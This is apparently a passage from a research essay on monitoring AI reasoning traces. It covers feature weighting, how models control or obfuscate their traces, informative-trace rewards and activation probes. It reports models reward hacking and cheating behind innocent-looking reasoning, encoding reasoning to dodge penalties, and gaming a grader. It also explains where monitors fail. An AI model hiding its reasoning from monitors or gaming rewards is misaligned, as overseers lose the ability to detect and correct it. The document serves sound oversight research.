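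Outside researchers can measure how much weight a monitor should give each feature of a trace only for models whose full traces they can obtain. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries, and Google's API returns a cryptographic signature instead of the text. A summary may omit the hedges and backtracks that a monitor would weigh, so the developers would have to do the measuring for these models.

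Each feature then needs a separate likelihood ratio for each question the monitor is used to answer. In an example from *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor examined the same trace on a science question twice. The trace matched when the monitor looked for an argument from the Pauli exclusion principle, but not when it looked for one from the binomial theorem. Similarly, "Wait" might have a ratio of 3 as evidence of a wrong answer and 1 as evidence of sabotage.

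Where nobody has measured how informative a feature's absence is, the safe choice is to give that absence a ratio of 1, which leaves the monitor's estimate unchanged. Absence is sometimes informative. In Pandey and colleagues' study, traces with no hedges led to right answers 96% of the time. But a trace's failure to mention an influence is much weaker evidence that there was none. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that in 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, neither the trace nor the final answer acknowledged it. The paper recommends flagging any difference between a trace and the final answer as possibly omitted reasoning, but this would flag far too much, because a short answer leaves out most of what a long trace contains.

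The monitor would have to check the activations for influences that traces tend to omit, for instance with a probe that detects when a model is following a hint. The probe also needs a measured ratio, and its signal may overlap with what the text already shows.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two features gives the right odds only if the features occur independently, both among traces with right answers and among traces with wrong ones. Features of a trace are rarely independent. For example, the sentence "Wait, maybe they charge delivery per chair" contains both a backtrack and a hedge.

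Suppose a monitor looks for wrong answers in 1,000 traces, and 200 of the traces end in a wrong answer. Hedges appear in 60% of those 200 traces and 20% of the other 800, a ratio of 3. Backtracks appear at the same rates, and many traces contain both.

| What the trace contains | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge and backtrack | 100 | 120 | 45% |
| Hedge only | 20 | 40 | 33% |
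| Backtrack only | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Neither | 60 | 600 | 9% |

A monitor that treats hedges and backtracks as independent multiplies their likelihood ratios, 3 and 3, to get 9. The prior odds of a wrong answer rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so the monitor estimates a 69% chance of error for traces with both features. The true share is 45%, only two points higher than for traces known to contain a hedge. The same assumption makes the monitor underestimate the chance of error for traces with neither feature, at 6% when the true share is 9%.

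A researcher can fix this by measuring the ratio for the combination, which here is 50% / 15%, or 3.3. But ten features make 1,024 combinations, most of them too rare to measure, so the researcher would have to fit a statistical model to all the features at once.

Real features appear to overlap in this way. Adding stated confidence to Pandey and colleagues' hedge-to-verify ratio raised the AUROC on full traces only from 0.77 to 0.80. If the two signals were independent and roughly normally distributed, the best combination would reach about 0.84. A crude method of combining them could also explain some of the shortfall.

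### The case against

Nearly all the measured weights come from multiple-choice questions and mathematics. When Boppana and colleagues forced an answer, it was always one of four letters. An agent that edits files for an hour has no list of options and may never state an answer.

Results may not even carry over from one kind of question to another. Roytburg and colleagues took 84,396 traces from 12 reasoning models and gave openings of different lengths to two much weaker models, which had to finish the problem. They call the weak models' accuracy, averaged over all the lengths, transfer utility. Transfer utility helped predict how well weak monitors could verify traces on mathematics and logic, but was less useful for traces that depended on facts.

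The weight a missing acknowledgement deserves also depends on the task. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot's replication on 11 models, found that models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but seldom did so when using the hint required computation. A missing acknowledgement is therefore stronger evidence that the model didn't use the hint when the hint is complex, and a single weight would be wrong for both simple and complex hints. However, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports consistently lower monitorability on harder tasks, so harder questions don't make monitoring easier in general.

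Labelling errors also weaken the ratios. In the invented study of purchases, sentences like "Wait, I left out delivery" had a ratio of 6 (60% against 10%). Suppose the judge correctly marks 80% of the traces that contain such a sentence and wrongly marks 10% of those that don't. The measured rates become 52% and 17%, and the ratio falls to about 3. This does little harm if the monitor uses the same judge on similar traces, because the measured ratio already includes the errors. But a judge that works well on school mathematics may make different mistakes on an agent's debugging notes.

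Detecting harmful intent also requires different evidence from predicting an answer. A probe may detect that an agent settled on its next action in the first sentence of its trace, but not whether that action is sabotage or a routine backup. Harmful intent is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 1 run out of 10,000, a feature with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises the probability only to about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, features can help a monitor choose which traces to examine, but they aren't enough evidence to accuse an agent.

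Counting features also discards context. "Wait, I left out delivery" and "Wait, the reviewer will see this file" both count as backtracks, but a monitor should flag only the second. Because the labels come from the trace, they can't contain more information than it does, so an ideal reader of the whole trace would never do worse than a selective one.

### What real readers miss

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) divide a monitor's error into two parts. An information gap means the monitor can't work out from the trace what the model will do. Elicitation error means the monitor would misjudge the model's output even if it knew what the output was. They expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, and cite cases in which misleading rationalisations distracted a monitor. Telling the monitor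 to discount stated reasons might reduce this error without hiding any text from it.

A monitor that reads the whole trace also gives some features more weight than others, but nobody has measured those weights. A language model may rate a trace as more reliable after reading "I've double-checked this", much as a person would, although most self-checks only repeat an earlier result. The concern that weights may not carry over to agents therefore applies to whole-trace reading too. Researchers have begun to test agents directly. Macar and colleagues measured the effects of plans and stated motives in a blackmail scenario, and Esakkiraja and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool.

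Text that seems redundant may still help a weak model that reads the trace. In Roytburg and colleagues' rankings, the long, repetitive traces of Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came first and third for transfer utility, while the concise traces of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, came eleventh. Across the models, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39. The abstract's claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest is too strong, because Kimi K2 Thinking and R1 were also among the most accurate. However, the weak models in this study were solving problems, not looking for misconduct.

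No published study seems to directly compare selective with whole-trace reading. A fair test would use agent runs with planted misconduct and compare a whole-trace monitor, a monitor that sees only weighted features, and one that has both, all at the same false-alarm rate. It would also measure the weights on types of task that the test doesn't include. Existing results on simple feature counts are mixed. Subhnil and colleagues' eleven text features predicted wrong answers almost as well as a probe, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's filter for bursts of backtracking did worse than a limit on length.

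### How well models control their traces

The weight a monitor gives a feature stays valid only while the model keeps writing that feature in the same circumstances. A model that could control its trace might deliberately break this pattern. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the trace, such as avoiding certain keywords or writing only in lowercase. Across 13 reasoning models, compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. The models often noted in the trace that they were failing to comply but still didn't correct it.

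Larger open-weight models complied somewhat more often, though the gain tapered off. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. OpenAI used an automatic optimiser to find prompts that increased control, but the gains barely extended to new kinds of instruction.

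These results are encouraging for selective reading, because a model that can't keep a keyword out of its trace would probably struggle to suppress its hedges. But following a user's arbitrary instruction is only a stand-in for hiding the model's own aim. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it doesn't know why models have so little control over their traces or whether that will change.

Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) was less optimistic. It measured this kind of control and what models can do without a trace. Models that predict text better before further training can reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent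 models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

The finding on reinforcement learning is in tension with the March result, which came from one small model trained only on mathematics and so may not represent the training of large commercial models. The two trends would also weaken different kinds of evidence. If a model can do more without writing, the absence of a step from its trace becomes less informative, and if it controls its wording better, hedges and backtracks may no longer appear when it is uncertain.

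Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also made traces easier to monitor in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, but very hard training tasks brought almost no gain, and allowing longer contexts could reduce the gain. A selective monitor would therefore need new measurements after each major round of training. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to traces and publish four indicators: how natural the traces are, how faithful they are, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the trace improves detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

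### Rewarding the wording

A developer could also invalidate a weight by accident. Suppose a model writes "Wait" in 60% of traces when it is unsure and 20% when it is sure, a ratio of 3. The developer takes the word as a sign of care and rewards traces that contain it. The model can earn this reward most easily by writing "Wait" everywhere. If the rates rise to 98% and 95%, the ratio drops to 1.03, and the word no longer helps a reader detect doubt. Because the reward depends only on the text, training does not favor preserving the link between the text and the model's internal state.

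Penalties can have a similar effect. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews several examples. When Baker and colleagues penalised bad reasoning in traces, models still cheated but wrote innocent-looking reasoning. When McCarthy and colleagues penalised particular strings, models encoded the reasoning in other ways. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* warns that training for shorter, more readable or more consistent traces could also stop them reflecting a model's internal reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not directly optimising the traces of its frontier models.

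That commitment may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examines training in which a monitor judges only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking traces too. A safe-looking trace can also make a safe output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces the trace. The paper offers a countermeasure for each problem, and together they balanced monitorability and performance better than ordinary training did.

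### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues instead reward a trace for being informative about the output, whatever its wording. During training, the model writes 16 traces and outputs for each prompt. The reward for each trace is based on

log P(output | its own trace) − log (average of P(output | trace) over all 16 traces)

If a trace gives its output a probability of 0.8 and the average over the 16 traces is 0.2, the value is log 4, or about 1.4. A trace scores zero if its output is just as likely after the other traces, so adding "Wait" to all of them doesn't raise the score. The average over many examples estimates the mutual information between trace and output, given the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that this mutual information must be above zero for a trace to help a monitor beyond what the prompt reveals, but that a positive value doesn't guarantee any help.

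Researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with loopholes. In a programming task, the model could pass by hard-coding the answers to two visible tests. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number. The third task was to translate theorems into the formal language Lean, and trivial statements passed the syntax check.

When rewarded only for passing, the mathematics and Lean models learned to write genuine-looking reasoning followed by a cheating output, although the training did not reward or penalize the trace itself. An extra reward for convincing a monitor made this worse and caused it in the programming model too. When Anwar and colleagues added the reward for informative traces, the monitor remained accurate on programming and mathematics. The programming model stopped cheating, and the mathematics model never started. The Lean model still cheated,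 but less often, and the monitor's accuracy there was less stable.

Anwar and colleagues also tested whether a model would exploit the new reward by copying its answer into the trace. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with a prompt revealing that the grader rewarded reasoning that let it predict the answer. With this prompt, 55% of traces contained at least two copies of the answer, compared with 4% under a standard prompt. With a more detailed prompt that explained how to exploit the reward, the share was 26%. A judge found explicit attempts at gaming in only about 1% of traces, and they conclude that such gaming made no meaningful difference to the estimated mutual information. Extra copies of the answer would still mislead a monitor that counts how often a model returns to an answer.

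A more serious limitation is that a justification written after the decision can satisfy the objective. If a model chooses in its first line and fills the rest with sham deliberation, the trace still predicts its output. The training may therefore help a monitor catch cheating, but it doesn't encourage hedges that match the model's uncertainty or stated reasons that match the causes of its decision. Anwar and colleagues also assume that the monitor looks for a property of the output, and they are unsure whether their analysis covers properties of the model itself, such as its awareness of its situation.

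Scoring traces for completeness doesn't solve this problem. On mathematics, traces from the model trained to convince the monitor scored 3.27 out of 4, almost the same as the 3.33 for traces from the model trained to write informative ones.

### Activation readouts in production

At least one developer already uses activations to monitor its models as they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. In such a system, the probes, which take little compute, could select which runs to read in full, so that the final judgement would not rely on feature counts.

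A probe can also test for misconduct directly, without using the answer. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes that detect this signal in real time.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made it a priority to monitor models by inspecting their activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team expects written reasoning to reveal less as more of a model's thinking happens internally, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these methods. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less monitorable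 than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's system card, predicts that traces will probably never be easier to monitor than they are now.

Tools that translate activations into text are one alternative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that used the team's natural language autoencoders outperformed those without them, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. But the autoencoders' descriptions often contain invented details, so an investigator would still have to check any alarm against the trace and the model's actions.
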